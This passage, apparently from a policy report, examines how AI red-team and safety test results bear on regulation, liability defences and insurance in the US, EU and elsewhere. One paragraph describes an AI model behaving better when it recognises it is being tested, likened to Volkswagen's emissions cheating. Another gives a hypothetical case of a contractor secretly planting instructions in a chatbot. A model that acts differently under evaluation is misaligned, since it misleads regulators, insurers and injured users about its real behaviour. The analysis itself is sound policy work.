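No US federal statute sets a general testing standard for AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Its most demanding rules cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and at what thresholds they act. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of risks from models they use internally. Fryc notes that developers must disclose whether and how far they incorporate national and international standards,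 but that the law doesn't require them to adopt any.

The California law defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A report could therefore comply without mentioning that the model sometimes gives dangerous cleaning advice. A customer injured by that advice would have to look for the test result in discovery.

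New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed would have barred large developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to record their tests in enough detail for others to replicate them. The governor negotiated a version much closer to California's law, under which developers publish their safety frameworks and, according to Fryc, disclose how they "handle" external standards. The original record-keeping rule would have been more useful to courts than another published summary, because experts could have used the records to rerun the tests.

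Neither law sets a testing method or a numerical pass mark. But a Californian developer has to follow the framework it publishes, so its own limits become enforceable. Suppose it promises not to release a model that gives an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon, its tests show that a new model does so, and it releases the model anyway. The attorney general can sue over the broken promise without proving where the limit should have been. But a developer can avoid this risk by promising something vague.

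The federal government has taken a different approach, based on early access to models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would see leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. However, on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article calls this a licensing system in practice.

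The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework. Without published methods or criteria, a developer can't show a jury what its model "passed". If officials looked at a model for 30 days and raised no objection, the model might have done well in demanding tests, or the officials might have tested only for cyberattacks or run out of time. A court should give the lack of objection very little weight as evidence that the product was safe for ordinary users.

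### When a filed report becomes evidence

A report written for a regulator can serve as evidence for the company years later. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires the company to prepare technical documentation, including test logs and dated, signed test reports, and to keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market. This file can show what the company tested before launch, against which threshold, and who approved the result, which is much more convincing than a reconstruction after an injury.

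Test records kept to prove compliance can also show that the company misled the regulator. Suppose a developer runs three rounds of 520 prompts on the same version of a model, fails two and reports only the one it passed. The numbers in its report are accurate, but the two omitted failures make the passing result much weaker evidence of safety.

The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models for intentionally or negligently supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in answer to a formal request. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. US federal law also makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency, even in a voluntary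 submission. A developer that honestly miscounts its trials is in a much better position under the American rules than one that hides failed rounds.

Volkswagen's diesel scandal shows how accurate test figures can support a false claim. Software in the cars detected official emissions tests and ran the emissions controls fully only during those tests, so the cars polluted far more on the road. In 2017, the company pleaded guilty to US criminal charges, including importing cars by means of false statements, and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

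An AI model that behaves better when it recognises a test could create a similar gap between test results and behaviour in use, even if nobody designed it to. A developer that doesn't know about the gap lacks Volkswagen's intent, but one that has measured it and files only the better figure will struggle to argue that its report was complete.

Regulators need some way to discover such omissions. The Commission can ask for the logs. According to the European Commission, its AI Office received information from developers and held technical discussions with them in the year before enforcement began, so it can compare a new report with what a company told it then. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also describes a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with AI developers. These could include an engineer who ran a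 round of tests missing from a report, who may be the only person outside management who knows about it.

An injured customer usually won't be able to read the regulator's copy of a test report. The AI Act protects confidential information and trade secrets that developers file. California lets developers redact what they publish, though they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. The customer should therefore request the report and its underlying logs from the company. If the report doesn't match the logs, the mismatch is evidence about the company's honesty as well as about the chatbot.

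### The argument over writing standards early

Companies have to decide how much to test before they launch a product. With a published standard, they would know in advance what a regulator would look for and could budget for it. Hurwitz and Lu think many firms support AI standards partly for this legal certainty and partly to calm political concern about their products.

Standards could also make attack success rates comparable by requiring every developer to use the same number of tries, the same judge and prompts from the same source. The prompts would have to be new, so that developers couldn't train their models on them.

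The main objection is that nobody has enough experience yet to know which tests predict injuries. Standards for older technologies often came after accidents. American engineers, for example, wrote their national boiler code in the 1910s, after decades of explosions, including one at a Massachusetts shoe factory in 1905 that killed 58 people. By then they knew a good deal about why boilers failed. Hurwitz and Lu think the current rush to write AI standards is historically unusual, though they acknowledge that they haven't tested this intuition.

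The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that it is still very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A committee that set a pass mark of 1 per cent today would be guessing, and publishing the figure in a numbered standard would make it look more scientific.

Critics also worry about who gets to write the standards. In slides that CEN and CENELEC (2026) published from an event for their committee officers, Europe's trade union confederation said that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. The confederation can give an opinion on a draft, but national standards bodies vote on it, and the confederation doesn't have an expert in each of the 34 bodies to influence them. A large AI company can much more easily pay staff to attend years of meetings.

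The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has been examining a complaint about JTC 21's transparency and the range of its experts. The Commission had told the complainant that it wasn't responsible for the standards process or its outcomes, which the Ombudsman found hard to reconcile with recent case law. In 2024, for instance, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them. If companies gain a legal presumption from a standard, a public authority should be accountable for its content.

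Company experts know how their models fail and which tests are practical, so excluding them from a standards committee would probably make its standards worse. Their influence matters most when the committee sets thresholds, because every developer would prefer a threshold that its current products already meet.

Efforts to publish standards faster have made the problem worse. Under an exceptional procedure that CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced in October 2025, a delayed AI standard can skip its final vote if members support the draft at the earlier enquiry stage. The committee then addresses their comments in the next version, so a standard could be published with known faults. CMS reports that several committee members warned that the faster process, which also used a smaller drafting group, could undermine consensus. The Commission's review before citation is a safeguard only if its reviewers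 are willing to reject a standard that industry and legislators have waited years for.

Standards bodies could avoid much of this difficulty by first standardizing how developers report tests. They could require exact counts, a stated trial unit, the judge's error rate and a list of every round without knowing what score is safe. These requirements would also make results easier to compare and omissions easier to prove. Standards bodies could then set pass marks later, product by product. Developers covered by Article 55 and California's law already have to report serious incidents to the authorities, and those reports could gradually give the people writing AI standards the accident experience they lack.

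## Statutes that reward testing with a legal defence

A court or regulator must decide how much weight to give a test report as evidence. A legislature can remove that step by passing a statute that shields companies from liability if they test in a certain way. Texas has such a defence. Colorado enacted one but replaced it before it took effect, and legislators elsewhere have proposed versions that would protect companies from lawsuits by injured customers as well as from state enforcement.

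### Who can sue under the Texas act

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, passed in 2025 as H.B. 149, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It added a short list of banned practices to the state's *Business and Commerce Code*, and nearly all of the bans depend on intent. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, harm to others or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A worse outcome for one group isn't enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate.

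Only the attorney general can sue under the act, but an injured person can file a complaint on the attorney general's website. The attorney general can then demand information from the company, including the metrics it uses to evaluate the system and the limitations it knows about, so the state can obtain red-team results long before any lawsuit. If a court finds a licensed business in violation, a state licensing agency can also sanction it on the attorney general's recommendation.

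Before suing, the attorney general must notify the company in writing and wait 60 days. If the company fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and makes any policy changes needed to prevent a repeat, the attorney general can't sue. Otherwise the company faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation it could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it couldn't. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day.

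The act also creates a rebuttable presumption that a company "used reasonable care as required under this chapter". This presumption is of limited use because none of the bans in the chapter depends on whether the company took reasonable care. Most depend on what the company intended, so taking care doesn't excuse a company that sets out to encourage crime. The presumption also doesn't reward testing, since it covers companies that have never tested anything.

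### A defence for finding a failure

Under section 552.105(e), a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred, through testing (including adversarial or red-team testing), by following state agencies' guidelines, or, subject to an extra condition, through an internal review process.

Testing gives a company a defence only if it uncovers a violation. For example, a marketing contractor might secretly instruct a company's chatbot to encourage customers to vandalise a rival's shop. If the company's red team uncovers the instruction, the company has a defence when the attorney general sues. If the red team sends 520 prompts to the same chatbot and finds no violation, the testing gives the company no defence.

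This reverses the usual position in negligence, where a failed test can show that the company knew about a danger. The rule makes some sense as an incentive, because a company that fears its test results will be used against it may stop testing. A clean result could still help the company argue that it never broke the law, but it can do so as ordinary evidence, without a special defence.

The defence sets no minimum quality for the testing, so a test of ten prompts counts if one of them reveals the violation. It also doesn't require the company to fix what it found, so on a literal reading a company could discover the contractor's instruction, leave it in place and still escape liability. A court might reject that reading because the 60-day procedure depends on a cure.

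The statute doesn't expressly require the company to discover the violation before the attorney general's notice arrives. A company might therefore commission a red team after receiving the notice and claim to have discovered the violation it describes. A judge could fairly answer that the company had already learned of the violation from the notice.

Two other provisions make the testing defence less important. A defendant isn't liable when another person uses its system in a prohibited way, whether or not the defendant tested for that. Much red-teaming simulates this kind of misuse, such as a user tricking a chatbot into writing messages that urge someone to self-harm. The attorney general also can't seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. A company therefore faces no penalty for failures found before launch, so the defence matters mostly for testing after launch.

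### Whether following a framework is enough

Commentators disagree about whether following a recognised risk-management framework is a defence in itself under the act. Fryc treats compliance with NIST's framework as a separate affirmative defence. On another reading, compliance is an added condition, so a company that finds a violation by red-teaming must also follow a framework to use the defence.

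The enacted text supports neither reading. It mentions frameworks only in the last of the four routes, paragraph (D). Read with the words that introduce the list, paragraph (D) protects a defendant that discovers a violation through an internal review process, if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. A company that follows a framework but discovers no violation has no defence under this paragraph. Because "or" separates the four routes, a company that discovers a violation by red-teaming doesn't need to follow any framework.

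A plausible reason for the difference is that almost any company can claim after the event that it had an internal review process, and requiring a framework makes that claim harder to invent. In any case, a company that has bought an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its Texas business shouldn't assume that the certificate gives it a legal defence.

### The injured customer in Texas

If the customer who followed the chatbot's advice and breathed poisonous gas had been in Texas, the attorney general would have no case under the ban on encouraging harm, because the company never aimed to hurt anyone. The company therefore wouldn't need the red-teaming defence.

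The company couldn't use the defence against the customer either. The defence protects "a defendant in an action under this section", which means a lawsuit by the attorney general. The customer would sue for negligence or a defective product, and those claims exist independently of the act. The chapter doesn't abolish them. It provides no basis for a private right of action "for a violation of this chapter or any other law", but this wording only stops people from using the chapter as the source of a private claim.

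If a company tests in the hope of using the Texas defence, a record of a failed test might help it against the state, but a customer who sues can demand the same record in discovery and use it to show that the company knew of the danger. Texas has given companies a reason to look for intentional misconduct in their systems, but little protection for finding the ordinary defects that injure people.

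### Colorado's defence and its removal

Colorado's earlier, stricter version, S.B. 24-205 (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), required companies to guard against unlawful discrimination by AI systems in areas such as employment and housing. A company had an affirmative defence if it discovered and cured a violation through user feedback it had encouraged, red-teaming as NIST defines or uses the term, or internal review.

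Colorado also required every company using the defence to comply with a framework, however it had found the violation. The company could follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 together, an equally demanding recognised alternative, or a framework designated by the attorney general. It had the burden of proving all this. Texas does not require a framework for red-teaming, though a reader who knows Colorado's law could easily assume it does.

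Like Texas, Colorado allowed only the attorney general to enforce the law. Its statute was more explicit about private lawsuits, limiting the defence to the attorney general's enforcement actions and leaving people's other legal claims unaffected.

No company ever got to use the defence. Colorado's law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

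The new law has no affirmative defence for testing. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* says the removal is less significant than it appears. The legislature also removed the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessments and the requirement for a risk-management programme, so a defence would have far fewer obligations to cover.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* mainly requires companies to give people notice and explanations when automated technology materially influences important decisions about them, such as whether to grant a loan. Test results still matter a little, because developers must tell the businesses that use their technology about its known limitations and risks, and a failed red-team test may reveal one. The law won't apply to the customer service chatbot if the company doesn't intend it to be used for such decisions and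 has a usage policy that forbids that use.

### Bills that would block product liability suits

Several state bills would go much further than either statute. Illinois S.B. 3502 and S.B. 3590, Maryland H.B. 712 and Vermont H. 792 offer a safe harbour from product liability litigation, where the plaintiff is usually an injured person, whereas the Texas defence works only against the state. Fryc describes the four bills as following the Texas approach, which understates the change.

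To qualify, a developer must carry out "testing, evaluation, verification, validation, and auditing" consistent with industry best practices. It must also send the state attorney general a data sheet with four kinds of information:

- the system's intended contexts and uses
- the training datasets, including their sources, their volume, whether they are proprietary and how they serve the product's purpose
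- the foreseeable risks the developer identified and how it managed them
- the results of red-teaming and the steps taken to reduce the risks it found

A deployer, meaning a business that puts the system to use, has an easier condition. It needs a risk-management framework that incorporates outside standards.

None of these conditions sets a pass mark. The developer has to report its red-team results, and reporting a bad result still meets that requirement. The requirement to test according to best practices could indirectly impose a passing score if the industry agreed on one, but it hasn't.

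All four bills were pending when Fryc wrote in the spring of 2026. Maryland's regular session ended in April and Vermont's two-year session also ended this year, so any bill that had not passed in those states would have to be reintroduced. The current Illinois legislature continues until January 2027.

Suppose one of these bills had been law when the customer was injured, and the chatbot company counted as a developer. Its testers had sent 520 prompts and received 26 dangerous replies. The company added a filter, didn't test again, and filed a data sheet that accurately reported the 26 failures and the filter. It would then have supplied the results and the steps it took, as the conditions Fryc quotes require. The customer's strongest reply would be that best practice required testing again after the fix, or testing with ordinary users' questions about mixing cleaning products.

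The dispute would then be much more about whether the company tested properly than about whether the chatbot was defective. In an ordinary product liability case, the customer could win by showing that the company had built a safer version and decided not to sell it. Under the safe harbour, that evidence might never matter if the testing and paperwork met the conditions.

A company that built its chatbot on someone else's model may also have trouble completing the data sheet, because it may not know what data the model was trained on. It would probably prefer to call itself a deployer, since it could then qualify by having the right framework, without filing any red-team results for the chatbot. This seems backwards in the case of the cleaning advice, because the company chose the chatbot's instructions and filters and is best placed to test them together.

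The customer's options would also depend on which claims the safe harbour covered. If a legislature protected companies only from strict liability, the customer could still sue for negligence and use the 26 failures to prove that the company knew of the problem. If the safe harbour covered every claim about a product's safety, the customer might have no remedy against the company.

Washington's H.B. 2157, a bill on automated decisions, would presume that developers and deployers meet its requirements if they follow NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, according to Fryc. They would not need a test result to qualify for this presumption.

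### Certification by an independent body

Legislators could let an outside assessor decide which developers get legal protection. California's S.B. 813, introduced in 2025 by State Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems. Developers of certified systems would have gained protection in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. The legislature didn't pass the bill that year.

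The effect of such a certificate in court depends on the form of the protection. If certification is a complete defence, the chatbot company can end the customer's lawsuit by proving it had a valid certificate. If it only creates a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, the customer loses much less, because they have to prove carelessness anyway, and they can still bring a strict liability claim.

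The legislature also wouldn't need to choose between a 1 per cent and a 0.1 per cent harm rate, because the certifier would have to decide what evidence was enough. A court that had to honour the certificate would want to know which version of the system the certifier examined and whether the certifier chose its own prompts or accepted the developer's.

The Center for Democracy and Technology thinks outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and draw on a wider range of expertise than internal review. Both are good reasons to give an independent report more weight as evidence, but weaker reasons to treat it as decisive, since the Center also finds little agreement on which AI risks matter most and how they might arise.

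A law can require independent testing without offering legal protection in return. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would require developers of the most capable models to undergo third-party audits and allow civil penalties for breaking key obligations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Anthropic has proposed a federal law with a similar duty. In New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), a spokesperson says it would require developers to test their most powerful models, tell the public what they find and submit the models to independent evaluation.

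The main laws and bills compare as follows. None of them sets a score.

| Law or bill | Trigger | Legal effect | Who is protected | Against whom | Must any score be reached? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas H.B. 149, in force | Discovering a violation, for instance by red-teaming | No liability under the act | Any defendant sued under the act | Attorney general | No |
| Colorado S.B. 24-205, replaced before it took effect | Discovering and curing a violation, and complying with recognised frameworks | Affirmative defence | Developers, deployers and others | Attorney general | No |
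| Illinois S.B. 3502 and S.B. 3590, Maryland H.B. 712, Vermont H. 792 | For developers, best-practice testing and a filed data sheet with red-team results; for deployers, a risk-management framework | Safe harbour from product liability suits | Developers and deployers | People bringing product liability claims | No |
| Washington H.B. 2157, bill | Following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 | Presumption of meeting the bill's requirements | Developers and deployers | Anyone alleging a breach of the bill | No |
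| California S.B. 813, 2025 bill | Certification by a private body that the state has designated | Protection in injury and property-damage suits | Developers of certified systems | Injured people | Left to the certifier |

### Federal drafts that would make lawsuits easier

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. That policy depends on injured people being able to sue, so a broad state safe harbour would remove some of the financial pressure that is supposed to make developers careful.

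Existing law may not create enough of that pressure. Legal experts told Eastland that few precedents settle who pays when an AI agent causes harm, or how careful its developer has to be. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when software acts by itself (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by their agents.

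Under the state safe-harbour bills, a developer that tested properly and filed its results could defeat a claim even if its product was dangerous, whereas under Trahan's draft it would have to pay even if its testing was excellent. A clean result offered only to prove care would therefore be irrelevant under the draft. Good tests would still save the developer money by preventing accidents, and the logs might help it show that its system hadn't caused the harm.

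The draft probably wouldn't help the chatbot's customer. It concerns AI agents, and the chatbot only gave advice, which the customer then followed. If the company had connected the same model to a cleaning robot that mixed the chemicals itself, a visitor who breathed the gas would have a much better argument that the draft applied.

Trahan also co-wrote the Great American AI Act with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Mandatory audits can easily coexist with strict liability, which applies even to developers who were not careless. An auditor looks for problems before release, and the developer still pays for any harm caused by problems the auditor misses.

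Other federal proposals would leave more room for test results as a defence. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill would expose developers and operators to civil and criminal liability. Stanciuc summarises the developer's duty as putting reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. Red-team results for the released product would be natural evidence of whether those limits were reasonable.

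Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that these developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and that the government could block certain models it judged unsafe. A developer could challenge that decision in federal court, where a judge might have to compare the developer's tests with the government's. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts on testing. As of September, who would run the tests was still in dispute, and the senators hadn't published the bill's text.

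An earlier discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, imposes a broader duty. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) says the draft requires both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. That would cover the chatbot company, which had foreseen dangerous cleaning advice.

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would let individuals bring federal claims against developers for defective design or failure to warn. A deployer could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without authorisation, but Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that the deployer could seek dismissal if the developer was available and solvent. A company sued by a customer over its chatbot's dangerous reply would therefore want test records showing that the model gave that reply as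 supplied. If the tests produced the reply only after the company had removed one of the developer's filters, the records would help the customer.

Federal law could also remove the state defences. The Senate negotiators' draft would override state AI laws, according to Stan. In Texas, Congress might then displace the act's bans and its red-teaming defence together, and developers would lose little. They would lose more if Congress displaced a state safe harbour from product liability as an AI law but left ordinary tort law alone. A developer that had tested and filed its results to earn protection would then lose it, and claimants could still ask for the results.

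## How insurers use test results

Few statutes protect a company from an injured customer's lawsuit on the ground that it tested its AI system. A chatbot company will therefore probably want insurance, and the insurer may ask for its test results.

### From an attack success rate to a premium

To set a premium, an insurer first calculates expected claims by multiplying the number of claims it expects in a year (the frequency) by their average cost (the severity). It then adds a margin in case the estimate is wrong, and an amount for its costs and profit.

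Suppose the underwriter reads the clean result on 520 prompts, compares the chatbot with similar ones, and estimates a harm rate of 0.1 per cent. This is a best estimate, so it is lower than the upper bound of 0.57 per cent. Converting the estimated rate into a number of claims requires several more assumptions, all invented for this example.

| Assumption | Running total for a year | Where the underwriter could get it |
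| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 message in 1,000 is an attack | 12,000 attacks | The company's traffic logs |
| 0.1% of attacks get a harmful reply | 12 harmful replies | The red-team report |
| 1 harmful reply in 100 injures someone | 0.12 injuries | Accident data, if any exist |
| 1 injury in 4 leads to a claim | 0.03 claims | Claims on similar products |
| The average claim costs $500,000 | $15,000 | Court awards and settlements |

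With another $15,000 for uncertainty and $10,000 for costs and profit, the premium is $40,000.

The red-team report supplies only one of the five assumptions. The insurer multiplies all five together to estimate expected claims, so a tenfold error in any of them changes the estimate tenfold. An underwriter who can't tell whether one harmful reply in ten or one in a thousand injures someone would gain little from another 5,000 test prompts.

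The table also leaves out customers who get a wrong answer to an honest question, and they are at least as likely to sue. Suppose 6,000 customers a year ask whether two cleaning products are safe to mix, the chatbot gets 0.1 per cent of the answers dangerously wrong, and one wrong answer in ten injures someone. That adds 0.15 claims a year, or $75,000, which is five times the figure for attacks.

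A test report can still save the company money. Without one, the underwriter might have assumed a harm rate of 0.3 per cent, and expected claims from attacks would have been $45,000 instead of $15,000.

### What AIUC-1 requires

The best-known attempt to connect adversarial tests to insurance is AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents written by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up. When the company launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it sets standards, conducts audits and offers liability cover priced according to how safe the system is.

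AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, includes the July 2026 version of the standard. The standard has 51 active requirements, some of them optional, in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Many concern safeguards and paperwork, such as filtering inputs, keeping logs and having a plan for when the system fails.

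Six requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. They cover resistance to attack, harmful outputs, outputs outside the system's intended scope, customer-specific risks, hallucinations (confident false statements) and unauthorised tool use. The dangerous cleaning advice would come under harmful outputs, which include "high-risk advice".

An accredited auditor checks the company's safeguards, and AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The certificate lasts a year if the company keeps up the quarterly tests. Between those tests, the company must do its own testing before it makes a major change. A chatbot company that replaced its model the day after a quarterly test could therefore run the new one for nearly three months based only on its own tests.

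None of the requirements sets a maximum failure rate. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Underwriting Superintelligence*, AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist said that much of the standard is about disclosure, because a hospital and a retailer will accept different risks. The nearest thing to a public pass rule comes from Harvey, a certified company. *The First Certified AI Agents in Legal* (2026) reports that Harvey's legal AI system went through more than 3,000 tests with "zero critical failures". Harvey doesn't explain what makes a failure critical or say how many lesser failures there were. The standard's taxonomy has 86 risk categories, so if the testers spread 3,000 tests evenly, each category got about 35. Passing all 35 wouldn't rule out a failure rate of 8 per cent.

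Companies can also fix problems before the final result. According to Schellman, the first accredited auditor, AIUC helps a company find and close gaps in its safeguards before the technical tests begin. Kvist said failure rates for certain attacks are sometimes as high as 25 per cent in the first round of tests, and that fixes often cut these rates by 90 per cent. A cut of that size would reduce a 25 per cent failure rate to 2.5 per cent, measured against attacks the company has already seen. An underwriter should also ask for the result on new attacks.

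Kvist admitted there is no neat rule for when to stop testing, since enough effort will breach any system. AIUC adds new attacks each quarter. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, reports in *AIUC-1 Explained* that AIUC hasn't published what happens to a company that fails a quarterly test. A company whose insurance depends on the certificate should settle the consequences of failing before it signs.

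### How the certificate leads to cover

AIUC's other co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, said in the same interview that insurers can put the frequency and severity of red-teaming failures straight into a pricing model. This is plausible for severity, because an insurer already knows roughly what it costs when, for example, a system leaks customers' bank details. It is much less plausible for frequency, because testers attack a system far more often than customers do, so the underwriter still needs most of the assumptions in the table.

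Dattani also suggested parametric cover, which pays an agreed sum, such as $1 million, when a defined event occurs. This avoids a long dispute about the size of the loss, but the parties could still argue about whether the event happened.

ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents for customer support and similar work, was the first company to buy a policy based on AIUC-1. ElevenLabs (2026) announced the policy on 11 February. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), it covers data leakage and financial loss caused by hallucinations. Based on that description, the policy might not cover the hospital bills of someone who breathed poisonous gas.

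The announcement on ElevenLabs' website says its agents underwent 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, "confirming their robustness". It doesn't give the number of failures, name the insurer, or state the policy's price, exclusions or limit (the most it will pay). Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the insurer trusted the tests. Offering $50 million of cover for a small premium would show far more confidence than offering $100,000 for a large one.

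For the chatbot company, certification probably wouldn't pay for itself through a lower premium. Kvist confirmed that it costs five to six figures a year, and the test report in the example saved about $30,000 in expected claims. The better reason to buy it is that large customers ask for it before signing a contract.

### The conflict of interest

AIUC wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and arranges the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser compares AIUC with the credit rating agencies, which collected fees from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. He adds that the company seeking certification chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify. A chatbot company could certify its safest product and leave out the one most customers use.

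AIUC's founders replied that the rating agencies didn't lose money directly when their ratings were wrong, whereas AIUC would. AIUC acts as a managing general agent, a firm that designs and prices policies on behalf of an insurer. Dattani said AIUC's pay will depend on the insurer's profit from those policies, so large losses would leave AIUC with little or nothing. Kvist added that insurers would then stop working with AIUC.

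This answer works well for companies that buy both the certificate and the insurance, but it is weaker for those that buy only the certificate, because AIUC collects the fee and doesn't share in any insurance loss if the system fails. AIUC also receives the fee at once, while lawsuits can take years. It risks its commission rather than its own capital. Mindgard reports that a licensed insurer pays the claims and that Beazley is among the insurers named as partners.

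AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes removing the conflict of interest by requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that the assessment would come from a company that has to pay if it is wrong. AIUC's arrangement partly achieves this. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside assessment, and that certificates should inform an institution's judgement without replacing it.

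### Exclusions and dedicated cover

Most businesses that use AI don't have dedicated AI insurance. They rely on general liability insurance, which typically covers injuries to customers, or on professional and cyber policies. Many of these policies don't mention AI, so people generally assume they cover it.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI. Since January, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy forms for American insurers, has offered standard wording for an optional exclusion in general liability policies. The exclusion removes cover for injuries and property damage arising from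 generative AI.

An insurer can choose whether to use an approved exclusion. If the chatbot company's insurer adds one at renewal, the company will have to pay the injured customer itself. Even a perfect test report wouldn't change that, because the exclusion applies regardless of how careful the company was.

Some established insurers, however, are offering AI cover. CSIS reports that CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, and that Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* mentions AI cover from Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re through Google Cloud, but calls such arrangements exceptions. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a single settlement, but according to CSIS, dedicated policies stop at $25 million to $50 million per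 customer, and OpenAI has reportedly been able to get only about $300 million of cover in total.

Insurers don't yet agree on what to ask about testing. Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how a company governs its AI, but these don't measure how often the system fails. CSIS finds no AI equivalent of the questionnaires that cyber insurers use to check a company's security. An underwriter who wanted to use test results would need the same details about versions and failed rounds that a court would. Munich Re evaluates the product itself, which is better still but would cost too much for a $40,000 policy.

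### One model, many policyholders

Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies like the chatbot company, each expected to make 0.03 claims a year from attacks. It collects $4 million a year in premiums and spends $1 million on costs and profit. The remaining $3 million is enough to pay six claims, and it expects three. If the claims are independent and each costs the average amount, the insurer will run short in about one year in 30.

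Now suppose all 100 chatbots use the same underlying model. Each year there is a 2 per cent chance that a published attack that works on all of them, or a faulty update from the model's developer, leads to claims against half the companies. The average rises only from three claims a year to four, which would justify adding $5,000 to each premium. But in a year when this happens, the insurer faces 50 extra claims and has to pay $25 million for them.

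Testing each chatbot separately wouldn't reveal the risk that many customers' chatbots could fail at once because they use the same model. Tests of 100 chatbots built on that model could all come back clean because nobody had yet discovered the attack or released the update that would make them fail. Even a test that found the weakness would show only that one chatbot had it, not how many of the insurer's other customers were exposed. The insurer has to ask every applicant which model it uses, and then limit how much cover it sells on any one model or buy reinsurance.

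A failure in shared software can cause losses at many organizations at once. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, puts the cost in the tens of billions of dollars. CSIS thinks no insurer has yet credibly priced the equivalent risk for AI models, which it compares to the risks of terrorism and pandemics.

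Certification could make the problem slightly worse. ElevenLabs says agents built on its platform are up to 75 per cent of the way to AIUC-1 certification because they come with its safeguards. This makes certification cheaper, but an attack that defeats those safeguards could affect all the agents that rely on them. Testing carries a similar danger, because insurers that all use the same 5,000 scenarios will miss the same weaknesses. AIUC itself warns that reliance on a few assessors or methods can produce "correlated false confidence".

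### Wrong answers on the application

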